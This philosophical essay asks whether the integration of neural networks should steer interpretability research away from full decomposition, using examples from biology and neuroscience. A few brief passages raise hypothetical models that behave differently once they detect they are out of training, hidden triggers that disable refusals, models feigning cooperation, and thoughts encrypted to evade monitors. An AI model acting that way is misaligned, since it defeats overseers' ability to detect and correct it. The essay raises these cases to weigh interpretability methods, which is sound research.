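# Whether signs of integration in neural networks should turn interpretability research away from full decomposition

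## What it means to call a neural network an integrated system

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do by finding the mechanisms inside them. Its most ambitious program is full decomposition, or complete reverse-engineering, which means dividing a network into parts that people can understand and that together account for nearly all of its behavior. Several generations of tools have failed to achieve this, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying. Some have concluded that networks are too integrated to be fully decomposed and that the field should work on methods that don't require a complete set of parts. Others expect better tools to show that full decomposition is possible. Much depends on what "integrated" means, because the word has a weak sense and a strong one, and only the strong one rules out full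 decomposition by definition.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation carried out in a stack of layers. Each layer holds many simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total (a common choice turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). The result, called the neuron's activation, passes to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares the weights to a binary computer program and the network's architecture to the exotic virtual machine that runs it.

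Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the program the network ends up running. The training procedure adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. During training, the network's components take on specialized roles that programmers usually do not anticipate. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend studying a sufficiently complex network by experiment, as a biologist studies an organism, instead of treating it as an artifact whose design someone already knows.

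### What a full decomposition would deliver

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. People understand its decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The goals listed include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous cognition, editing its internal mechanisms, and predicting how it will act in untested situations.

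An episode that Kästner and Crook describe gives an idea of the attraction. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had given no warning of this. Researchers then looked inside and found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, after which the mistake was easy to explain and to predict. (They managed this without decomposing the whole of CLIP, so the episode supports looking inside networks more than it supports full decomposition in particular.)

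Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse-engineering as a process of three steps, the first of which is to divide the network into simpler parts. Single neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) are poor choices for these parts because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Some representations also seem to spread over several layers. Researchers have therefore looked for units that don't correspond to single components of the architecture. Most often these are directions in the space of a layer's activations, which researchers try to find with small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders.

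The second step is to describe what each part does. A description can cover what activates the part, what its activity causes later in the network, or preferably both. To find what activates a part, researchers might collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. To find its effects, they might switch it off, or copy in its activation from a different input, and watch how the output changes.

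The third step is to validate the description, which until then is only a hypothesis. A good description should let someone predict how active the part will be on new inputs. A harder test is to replace the trained part with one built by hand. Cammarata and colleagues, whose work the review cites, did this with simple replacements for the curve detectors in an image model. If the description fails, the researcher has to improve either the description or how the network was divided into parts, and the cycle starts again.

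Researchers who take the simpler route of guessing a network's parts in advance, based on how a person would do the task, risk guessing wrong. Sharkey and colleagues give a small example. Researchers trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might. Researchers recognized the method only afterwards.

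### From simple localization to integrated systems

The vocabulary of integration comes from the philosophy of biology. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) examined how life scientists explain complicated systems, drawing on cases from cell biology, cognitive neuroscience and genetics. Their account centers on two strategies. Scientists decompose a system when they divide it into parts and state what each contributes to the behavior of the whole, and they localize a task when they assign it to the part that carries it out. Bechtel and Richardson treat both as heuristics, which are useful but can fail because nature does not always divide into parts and levels. The book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, connects these heuristics with the limits of human thought. People start from a simplified model and correct it rather than search every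 possibility. On this view, a bad first guess can still be useful, since "failures of localization can be as revealing as successes."

*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) uses research on language in the brain to illustrate the path that the corrections tend to follow. Research often begins with simple localization, which attributes a whole activity to a single component. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex, and many of his readers thought he had found the area responsible for language as a whole.

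New evidence then shows where the simple account falls short, and researchers move to complex localization, in which several components each perform part of the activity. In 1874, for example, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language-related tasks and assigned them to different brain areas. In this kind of account, the system still works like a production line, with each component passing its work to the next. Researchers often go on to discover feedback, which lets later components influence earlier ones and the system regulate itself. Bechtel and Richardson call a system with such feedback an integrated system.

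Bechtel takes the integrated model of language from Terrence Deacon's 1997 work. Deacon drew on experiments that used electrical stimulation to inject noise into different parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. Stimulation over a wide range of areas interrupted language, which is evidence against a single language center. But the kind of interruption varied by site, in a roughly concentric pattern. Noise close to the motor cortex disturbed the movements of speech, and noise farther away, in front or behind, began to disturb syntax and meaning. Deacon hypothesized that areas affecting the same activity have two-way connections and settle together into a stable state, then pass the result toward the areas that control the mouth and throat. Neighboring areas can settle faster than distant ones, so fast processes may tend to occupy compact regions, while slow ones may be more spread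 out.

### Weak and strong integration

Deacon's picture involves far more interaction than Broca's, but the parts still have jobs. Bechtel stresses that in an integrated system "components still carry out specific tasks," only in a highly interactive way. They need just enough independence for a researcher to state what each one does. Another of his examples is the visual system of the macaque monkey. Felleman and van Essen's 1991 map shows 32 regions with roughly 300 sets of connections among them, about a third of all those possible, and the great majority run in both directions. Even so, some regions process color, others shape, and others movement. This is integration in the weak sense, in which the parts have distinct tasks but constantly influence one another.

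The centrifugal governor that James Watt used on the steam engine is an older and simpler example. Its spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine and lets the arms drop again. Every part of this loop continuously affects every other part. Bechtel nonetheless identifies a task for each part. The arms, for example, convert the flywheel's speed into an angle that the linkage can use. He concedes that these tasks do not match the steps an engineer would write in a computer program that regulates speed. Someone who looked for the program's steps in the governor would not find them, and might wrongly conclude that it had no parts with distinct tasks.

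A system is integrated in the strong sense if no division into parts with distinct tasks explains its behavior. In a strongly integrated network, each part's contribution would depend so heavily on the state of all the others that no statement of the form "this part does that" would hold from one input to the next. Some philosophers of biology think that nature contains systems like this. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already has explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the difficulty to the organisms themselves, because context and global constraints shape what their parts do. Whether heavy interaction is ever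 enough to establish strong integration is a separate dispute, and *Getting over Atomism* argues directly against the inference.

The brain examples do not carry over to AI perfectly. Within a single pass through a transformer, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, and a loop arises only when the model's output text is fed back as input. So when people call a language model integrated, they more likely mean that influence among its parts is dense than that it has feedback in the engineer's sense.

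Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, tried to capture density of influence with the term near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them, though the latter are not negligible. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* gives the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies throughout the building. After several hours it has evened out among the cubicles in each room, but the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, Simon's idea was one of those that came together in Bechtel and Richardson's book.

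Simon describes this with a table of coefficients r<sub>ij</sub>, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. In his example the coefficient is 100 for adjoining cubicles in the same room and only 1 or 2 for cubicles separated by a room's wall. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

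Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how small the cross-room numbers must be. It differs from weak integration, which depends on whether the parts have distinct tasks, however strongly they interact. The governor's parts, for example, have distinct tasks but are very tightly coupled. A network could also be far from nearly decomposable and still be only weakly integrated, though its parts would presumably be harder to find.

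Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, despite being a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, because complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable subassemblies. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, adjusts all of a network's weights together instead of assembling the network from finished pieces, so his argument does not directly show that neural networks are nearly decomposable.

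### What a verdict of integration may report

Suppose a team applies its best tools to a network, finds that the resulting parts leave much of the behavior unexplained, and concludes that the network is too integrated to take apart. That conclusion could mean any of three different things.

Calling a neural network integrated may mean that the network itself has no parts with distinct tasks. If so, better tools for finding parts would only show more precisely that there are none. Researchers who want full decomposition would then have to try training different networks in ways that encourage separable parts from the start.

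Failure to decompose a network may instead reflect a limit of present methods. The parts may exist, but the tools divide the network in the wrong places, as they would for someone looking for program steps in Watt's governor. A better method could then overturn the conclusion that the network can't be decomposed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some apparent failures come from the standard of success. Depending on the experimenter's settings, a sparse autoencoder may break a network's activity into a few coarse units or many fine ones, with no principled ground for choosing between them. This looks like a defect if a network has one true set of parts, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it does. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, and a network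 too might admit several useful divisions. That seems right, but it does not help a team if none of its divisions predicts the network's behavior.

The third possibility is that the tools find real parts, but too many parts and interactions for anyone to understand. Simon wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may "escape our observation and understanding," because working out their behavior would take more memory and calculating power than people have. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only looks hierarchical because they cannot observe or understand the aspects that are not. If human comprehension is the limit, a more accurate division would do little good on its own. A shorter description at a higher level might help, as might software that handles the detail and answers particular questions about it.

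A large unexplained remainder is compatible with all of these cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Sharkey and colleagues point to networks whose weights researchers have set by hand, so that the correct account is known beforehand. If a tool fails on such a network, the tool is at fault. If it succeeds there but fails on a trained network of similar size, that is some evidence that the trained network is the source of the failure, though hand-built networks may simply be easier to analyze.

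### The alternatives: probing, steering and behavioral evaluation

Researchers who give up on full decomposition have three main alternatives. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might record the activations while the model processes statements already labeled true or false, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Sharkey and colleagues note two weaknesses: someone must choose the concept and label good examples in advance, and a successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the property, not that the model uses it.

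Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while the model runs. For example, adding a direction associated with refusing requests might make the model refuse more often, and removing it might make the model refuse less often. Unlike a probe, steering intervenes on the model, so it provides some evidence about what causes the model's behavior.

Behavioral evaluation tests a model through its inputs and outputs without reading its activations. The outputs include any reasoning the model writes before it answers, but Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which such reasoning did not entirely reflect how the model reached its decision. Kästner and Crook raise the more basic problem that there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all.

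All three can be useful whether or not a network has a complete set of understandable parts, so they appeal to anyone who concludes that a network is integrated. But they are not strictly alternatives to decomposition. Williams and colleagues point out that carefully designed behavioral tests, especially ones that map odd failures and edge cases, also help researchers work out which mechanism to look for.

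Most people who argue for moving effort toward these methods do not seem to use the philosophers' phrase "integrated systems" to make their case. Williams and colleagues, for instance, mention Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is "reductionist." That could mean that networks have no parts with distinct tasks, which is strong integration. It could also mean that the parts exist but the useful explanations are at a higher level, which is compatible with weak integration. Someone who complains that current tools leave too much of a model's activity unexplained is not committed to either kind of integration.

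## Whether integration implies that decomposition must fail

Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism is part of a longer argument, which they make in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They list methods that have disappointed, but they also argue on conceptual grounds that the whole approach is a poor fit for neural networks. If that argument worked, it would settle a good deal before anyone looked at an experiment. It has roughly five steps:

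1. Neural networks are complex systems. They have huge numbers of components with countless weak, nonlinear connections among them, and they show emergent properties, which appear only once a system is complex enough.
2. Scientists do better with complex systems when they start from higher-level properties than when they trace the smallest interactions. Meteorologists, for instance, don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere.
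3. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and nobody is likely to compress that into an explanation a person can hold in mind.
4. Compression loses the edge cases, which is often where the risks are.
5. Researchers should therefore work from the top down, for example with representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units and uses them to monitor and change a model's behavior.

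The claims about complex systems and the claims about compression are separate arguments. Someone could believe that networks have cleanly separated parts and still doubt that a person could understand all of them.

The weather comparison is a weaker argument against decomposition than it seems. Meteorologists ignore single molecules, but they still divide the atmosphere into larger parts, such as fronts, air masses and storms, and say what each one does. Representation engineering arguably does the same, since a direction in a model's activations that tracks honesty is a part of the model's activity with a stated role. The comparison is a good reason not to begin with single neurons, but most researchers who want full decomposition have already given up on them.

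The argument rules out decomposition altogether only if the components also depend on one another so heavily that no division into parts would work. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to this premise when they observe that models often keep most of their behavior after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organization among components matters more than the components do. But redundancy among the layers would also preserve that behavior. If a plane can fly on either of its two engines, both engines still have a job, but someone who switched off one at a time might miss it.

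They also point out that people can't explain many of their own choices, such as why they parked in one space and not the one beside it. This shows that a system can be bad at reporting on itself, but it provides little evidence about what a researcher could find by measuring the system from outside.

### The same argument about brains

Philosophers of neuroscience have spent longer on the missing premise. In *After the Philosophy of Mind*, Chemero and Silberstein (2008) contrasted mechanistic explanation with dynamical explanation, which describes how the state of a whole system changes over time. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, they argued that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, so the violations they see in neuroscience are a problem for the mechanistic view in general. They think the layout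 of the brain's connections and the dynamics that run on it explain those cases.

The follow-up chapter turns this into a dilemma for defenders of mechanistic explanation. If they insist on decomposition and localization, many biological systems are counterexamples, but if they relax these requirements until every system meets them, "mechanistic" no longer picks out any particular kind of explanation.

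Silberstein and his colleagues have since developed a positive view called contextual emergence. Burnston describes one of their examples in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*. When a container of fluid has a temperature difference across it, the fluid can organize into units that circulate in regular patterns. The container and the temperature difference produce this organization, which then constrains how individual particles move and cancels out small disturbances. On this view, the larger pattern partly determines what the parts do, so it is a mistake to start an explanation from the parts.

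Rathkopf (2015) defines non-decomposability more exactly in *Network representation and complex systems*. A system is non-decomposable if the behavior of any part, even over a short time, depends on the behavior of many other individual parts. It is completely non-decomposable if the behavior of any part depends on that of every other part. "Part" here includes groups of elements, so no grouping will produce nearly independent units.

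His main example is an epidemic. A standard model divides a population into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = δR − βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI − δR

Here β sets how easily the disease spreads, γ how quickly people recover, and δ how quickly their immunity wears off. Each term on the right appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, because anyone who leaves one group enters another. A change in one group therefore changes another at once, so the three groups can't serve as nearly independent parts.

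The standard model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In 1998 Watts and Strogatz replaced this assumption with a network of contacts. They began with a ring of people, each tied to their nearest neighbors, then moved each tie with a fixed probability to a randomly chosen person. A very small share of long-range ties greatly shortened the typical path between two people, even though people's contacts still mostly knew one another. (In a fully random network of n people with k contacts each, the average path is about ln(n)/ln(k) steps, or six steps for a million people with ten contacts each.) These shorter paths meant that a much less infectious disease could reach half the population.

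Tightly knit clusters of people don't work as parts either, because whether a cluster catches the disease depends immediately on whether its outside contacts have it. Rathkopf concludes that the whole pattern of contacts explains the fast spread.

Rathkopf still thinks such systems can be explained. In a study of traffic in San Francisco and Boston, Wang and colleagues used a measure called betweenness, which is the share of all the shortest routes through a network that run along a given road. Calculating it requires searching the entire street map, but the result is one number per road. Adding betweenness to information about how many people want to reach the places on that road improved predictions of traffic. So even a completely non-decomposable system can have short and useful explanations. But Rathkopf thinks it can't have a mechanistic explanation, because that would require each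 substructure to contribute to the whole in a relatively consistent way.

### Burnston's reply

In *Getting over Atomism*, Daniel Burnston, a philosopher of neuroscience, rejects the "holist inference", his term for concluding that decomposition fails because a system is complex. He argues that complexity rules out only one kind of decomposition, which he calls atomism.

Atomism combines two claims. The first, intrinsicality, is that researchers can specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system. A change in the surroundings might stop the part from working but wouldn't change its function. The second, priority, is that explanation always runs from these intrinsic functions to the behavior of the whole. Together they imply that each part has one fixed function. Burnston agrees with the holists that the brain doesn't work this way, though he understands the appeal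 of explaining all of a system's flexibility as the recombination of a short list of functions.

Contextual decomposition requires less. Researchers must be able to say what function each part performs in a given context, and the parts must differ in how their functions vary across contexts. Burnston's example is MT, a visual area that neuroscientists usually describe as processing motion. MT also represents depth, and about 94 percent of its cells respond to both, so splitting MT into a motion half and a depth half would not save the one-function account. Yet MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, and generalizations like this let researchers predict what MT will do in a new case.

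Burnston proposes that the same cells can do different jobs through multiplexing, in which several signals share one channel, as radio stations share the air by using different frequencies. The combined electrical activity of thousands of neurons rises and falls in rhythms, and the meaning of a cell's firing can depend on its timing relative to these rhythms. Suppose a group of cells fires equally often for light and dark stimuli, so the firing rate alone doesn't distinguish them. If the cells fire at the peak of the rhythm for dark stimuli and at the trough for light ones, other brain areas can use the timing to distinguish them.

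Canolty and colleagues tested something like this in monkeys. They recorded cells in the motor cortex while the animals reached for a target with an arm, and while they moved a computer cursor by controlling the signal at an electrode in the same area. The same cells took part in both tasks, but their firing followed the background rhythm differently during reaching than during cursor control, and each pattern returned whenever the monkeys repeated that task. On Burnston's reading, these cells have a different function in each context, and the rhythm helps explain how they switch.

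Another of his cases bears directly on Rathkopf's proposal. In experiments by Ekstrom, Watrous and colleagues, people drove a virtual passenger between stores in a virtual neighborhood, then answered questions about which stores were close together or which they had visited first. Several areas involved in memory synchronized at 1 to 4 cycles per second for the questions about space and at 7 to 10 for the questions about time. The researchers also computed each area's betweenness and the number of areas it synchronized with. Rathkopf offers these whole-network measures as an alternative to decomposition, but the researchers used them to assign the medial temporal lobe a task. They proposed that it coordinates the slow rhythm across the rest of the network.

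Burnston admits that the studies he relies on are mostly correlational, although he also cites an experiment in which interrupting the synchrony between two areas of the rat brain impaired memory storage. He concludes only that complexity by itself doesn't show that decomposition fails, which leaves open whether every complex system can be decomposed.

### Van Gelder, Bechtel and the Watt governor

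Bechtel had made a related reply to the philosopher Timothy van Gelder in the 1990s. Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary governor that controls the engine by running a computer program. A different subunit could carry out each step of the program. Van Gelder thought that such division usually occurs together with computation, internal representations and step-by-step operation, and that Watt's device has none of these features.

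Bechtel answers that the governor's parts have their own tasks, even though these aren't the program's steps. The governor is also a problem for Rathkopf's definition, because it is so tightly coupled that it comes close to being completely non-decomposable in his sense.

The governor doesn't settle the question for brains or neural networks, though, because its arms always have the same function. Burnston's cases address whether decomposition still works when the parts' functions change.

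### How far the reply carries over to neural networks

Bechtel mentions a small neural network system in which a division of labor arose during training. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) built it from three separate networks and a fourth, the gating network, that selected which of the three would respond to an input. The system had to report either where a letter was or which letter it was. During training, a simple network with no intermediate layer came to handle the "where" task and a network with an intermediate layer came to handle the "which" task, although nobody had assigned them these tasks.

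Burnston argues that a context-sensitive system can be explained mechanistically as long as researchers can discover the mechanisms that recognize the context and reorganize the parts' functions to suit it. The gating network is roughly such a mechanism. But the 1991 system is weak evidence about language models, because its designers built it out of separate networks.

Contextual decomposition might also fail for a language model in a way that it does not for MT. If a component's function changed with every prompt, a researcher could perhaps still say what it did on each one, and so technically meet Burnston's first condition. But even an entirely accurate list of these functions would not help predict what the component will do on the next prompt. A contextual decomposition explains something only if there are far fewer contexts than prompts, and if researchers can tell which context a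 new prompt belongs to without first observing the component's behavior.

According to Burnston, Silberstein objects that mechanists who accept this much context-dependence have weakened decomposition so far that they are just describing contextual emergence in their own vocabulary. Burnston responds that the dispute is about scientific practice and that the two sides give researchers different advice. Researchers who follow Burnston will look for lower-level mechanisms that switch the functions, while those who follow Silberstein will treat the larger organization as explanatory by itself.

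Neural networks allow a more direct test. A team could use one set of prompts to describe what a component does in each of several contexts, then predict its effects on a fresh set. If the predictions did no better than chance, even with other ways of dividing the prompts into contexts, the case for strong integration would be stronger. If the predictions succeeded, it would be hard to maintain that contextual decomposition is empty.

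Some apparent failures of decomposition can be interpreted differently on this view. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and to very different sentences in another. An atomist would say the description of the neuron failed. A contextualist can say that the neuron has two functions, but would then need to explain which difference between the datasets changes its function, because otherwise the second function only excuses the failure of the first.

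Burnston discusses two objections that matter more for AI than for the brain. One is that contextual decomposition leaves researchers with a hodgepodge of single cases. He answers that the brain seems to have stable arrangements for attention, memory and decision-making, but that researchers have to discover how far each one extends. Researchers would likewise have to find out whether language models have such arrangements, and how many.

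The other objection concerns a regress. To explain why a part has its present function, a researcher may have to cite the state of another part, then whatever put that part in its state, and so on. Burnston accepts that some systems may be so causally integrated that the regress has no natural stopping point. Within a single pass through a transformer, it ends at the text the model received, though the trace back to that text might include most of the network.

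Researchers can also record every activation in a neural network and rerun the same input with a single change, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly argues for ambitious research on the grounds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than biological systems. These advantages should help researchers find the contexts in which a component changes its function, but they don't limit how many such contexts there are.

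Decomposition could plausibly succeed only locally. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher's post defending full understanding as a goal, asks whether small regions of the data might each have a valid mechanistic explanation even though no global explanation exists. People could use these local explanations for familiar prompts. The explanations would be least reliable for prompts near the borders between regions or outside all of them, which are probably the prompts a safety team would care about most.

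### Whether an explanation could be short enough to use

Burnston's reply does not answer the compression argument, which is about what people can comprehend. If anything, contextual decomposition makes comprehension harder. Burnston cites a review of brain-imaging data in which the average cortical area took part in at least nine distinct types of task. Describing a part like that takes at least nine entries instead of one, plus an account of when each applies.

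Hendrycks and Hiscott imagine explaining a model that takes up terabytes in under a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which would mean compressing it by a factor of more than a billion. They add that if anyone managed this, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

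This is a convincing argument that no one will ever hold a complete account of a large model in their head. But it is strange to require an explanation to fit in a paragraph. Much of a model's bulk presumably stores facts about the world, and a long list of facts need not be hard to understand. For example, anyone can look up a number in a telephone directory, even though a paragraph could not usefully summarize it.

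The point about smaller models also holds only for explanations detailed enough to rebuild the model's behavior, and many useful explanations are much less detailed. One example comes from the comments on *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it. But someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win, even if they had never seen it play, and that short prediction doesn't contain enough information to build a chess program.

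The post makes a stronger version of the argument. It suggests that advanced AI systems, together with their environments, may be computationally irreducible, which means that no simplified model can predict what they will do before they do it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without working through every moment in between, but ecologists can't do this for a forest. They may be able to forecast its overall mix of species, but not which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy. The post argues by analogy that only rough predictions about AI are likely to be robust, and that these will probably cover rather little.

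The conjecture that AI systems are irreducible in this sense rests mostly on their likeness to living systems. Even if it is right, rough predictions may be enough for some purposes, and making them may depend on knowing the fine detail. The commenter with the AlphaZero example imagines researchers who find a computation that seems to check whether a model is still in training. They change its result, and the model begins trying to scam people. The commenter calls this scenario unrealistically optimistic but doesn't see how irreducibility rules it out. That seems right, because the researchers never have to predict the model's exact words.

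Lost edge cases are a more serious worry. People who look for general patterns do tend to overlook exceptions, and a summary of a model could easily leave out the one strange input that matters. But this worry applies at least as strongly to representation engineering as to decomposition, because a single direction that stands for honesty compresses a model's activity far more than a list of thousands of features does. Hendrycks and Hiscott might answer that top-down methods let researchers change a model directly and then check the result, but those checks cover only the cases that someone thought to try. The risk of losing edge cases is a reason for caution with every method, not for the shift they recommend.

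### Loading only the detail that a question needs

One response to the compression argument is that nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Researchers could store a complete decomposition and look up the parts that bear on a given question, as programmers do with large bodies of code. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar hope. It compares today's methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Full understanding would be most valuable where outward behavior can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to.

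A commenter on the post doubts that looking things up solves the problem, because to be certain of an answer, a person would also have to know that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Checking this would require all the detail the person was trying to avoid. For example, a team could fully understand the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and still not know that another part of the network switches it off whenever a rare phrase appears.

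How much this matters depends on the question. One well-supported discovery is enough to show that a model has a component that detects tests. But assurances of safety are usually claims about every part of a model, such as the claim that nothing in it will override its refusals.

Researchers can look for hidden structure by replacing the activity of everything outside a circuit with its average over a broad sample of training text. If the behavior persists, the rest of the network wasn't needed for it on the inputs they tested. The rest could still affect the behavior on other inputs, and the tests would probably miss a sufficiently rare phrase. The post calls for the field to adopt stricter tests than this one, and reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests available.

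A program could search the whole decomposition for anything that can affect the refusal circuit and show a person only what it found. The commenter's strictest definition of full human understanding excludes handing questions to another system in this way, but that seems too demanding for practical purposes, since engineers already depend on programs to check things that no person could check by hand. Looking up parts on demand would reduce how much a person has to remember, but the decomposition would still have to cover nearly everything, because the program can't search what the decomposition leaves out.

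The commenter also considers a more modest hope, that partial understanding could make answers much more reliable than other methods do, without proving them. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but two findings made it look harder in practice. One is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. The other is "negative heads," attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the network favors. Both can mislead someone who has looked at only some of the parts. The commenter still wants researchers to pursue the ambitious work, partly because it seems more likely to carry over to future systems very different from today's.

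Hidden structure is also a problem for alternatives to full decomposition. Another commenter on the post warns that in the worst case a model might encrypt its thoughts, so that simpler monitoring methods couldn't read them. A probe that finds no deception is open to the same doubt as the refusal circuit, because the model may represent deception in a form that never appeared in the probe's training data.

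## What the history of biology and neuroscience shows about such verdicts

Biologists have several times attributed an activity to a whole organism or organ, and their successors have later assigned it to parts. This history is one reason to expect that better tools will let researchers decompose neural networks. If verdicts of integration are usually overturned in this way, the current one about neural networks is probably premature. But in other cases, which are easier to forget, better tools confirmed that an activity was widespread.

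### Fermentation

In the mid-19th century, Louis Pasteur concluded that yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide only as part of its life as a whole cell. According to the chemist Eduard Buchner's Nobel lecture, *Cell-Free Fermentation*, Pasteur's systematic experiments over more than a decade convinced other scientists that fermentation never occurs in nature without live yeast. Moritz Traube had proposed instead, in 1858, that a protein from the yeast cells causes fermentation, but nobody had separated such a protein from the cells.

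Buchner succeeded by grinding a kilogram of brewers' yeast with quartz sand and a fine mineral powder, then squeezing the paste in a hydraulic press at up to 500 atmospheres. *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells* (1897) reports that this produced half a liter of clear yellow juice. When he mixed the juice with a strong sugar solution, gas began to bubble off within an hour and continued for days. Like living yeast, the juice fermented glucose, fructose and maltose but not lactose.

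In case some living cells had slipped through the press, Buchner passed the juice through a filter that holds back all yeast cells. The juice still fermented sugar, though more slowly. Saturating the mixture with chloroform did not stop fermentation either. Critics then suggested that the juice contained dissolved living matter. According to *Enzymes*, a chapter in an old textbook of physiological chemistry, Buchner and his collaborators answered this objection well enough to settle the question.

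Buchner's paper also suggests why earlier attempts had failed. Chemists could extract another yeast enzyme, invertin, from yeast killed by heating at 150 degrees for an hour. The fermenting substance, which Buchner named zymase, lost most or all of its power at 40 to 50 degrees, and alcohol made it insoluble. A method that worked for invertin would therefore have destroyed zymase.

Pasteur's observations were sound, and Buchner still believed that living cells made the enzyme. Fermentation had always occurred alongside whole cells, and the mistake was to infer from this that no part of a cell could ferment sugar. Buchner's account was also too simple. The textbook chapter already allowed for a "mixture of enzymes," and biochemists later found that zymase was a series of them.

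The vitalists, who denied that mechanisms could explain life, also deserve some credit. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note in *Mechanistic Explanation and the Nature-Nurture Controversy* that the vitalists' criticism exposed how crude the early mechanical accounts of organisms were. From the 1860s, biologists, beginning with Claude Bernard, paid much more attention to how an organism's parts were organized.

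### Memory and the cortex

Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* recounts two verdicts of this kind from neuroscience. In 1824 Pierre Flourens concluded that the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, worked as a single whole. He had removed pieces of pigeons' brains and found that the cerebrum, the cerebellum and the brain stem had different functions. Within the cerebrum, however, the harm seemed to depend only on how much he removed. He found no regions specialized for perception, memory or problem solving.

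Mild electrical stimulation, then a new tool, helped overturn this verdict. In 1870 Fritsch and Hitzig stimulated the cortex of dogs and linked muscle control to particular regions. Their work, together with studies of brain damage in patients and animals, made it implausible that nothing in the cortex was localized.

By 1950 Karl Lashley was defending a narrower verdict. He accepted that basic sensory and motor processing had fixed locations, but he thought memory depended on large association areas that worked by "mass action," meaning that performance fell in proportion to the amount of cortex lost, wherever the loss was. His evidence came largely from rats that had learned to run mazes. He removed different pieces of their cortex and never found a piece that held the memory.

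The later tool tagged the cells that were active while an animal learned something. Researchers call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram, a term that *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) credits to Richard Semon. Certain genes switch on when a neuron has been active. Researchers can link one of these genes to a label that marks the neurons active in a chosen period. They can also use the gene to make those neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash of light will activate them later.

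Most experiments use fear. A mouse receives a shock in one box and later freezes when it returns there. If stimulating the tagged cells makes the mouse freeze in a different, harmless box, researchers infer that it has recalled the memory. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* reports that stimulating tagged cells in the hippocampus can trigger recall. *Engram neurons*, a review, also describes natural recall. When mice recalled a fear memory, tagged cells in the amygdala became active again, and their rate of reactivation predicted the strength of the memory.

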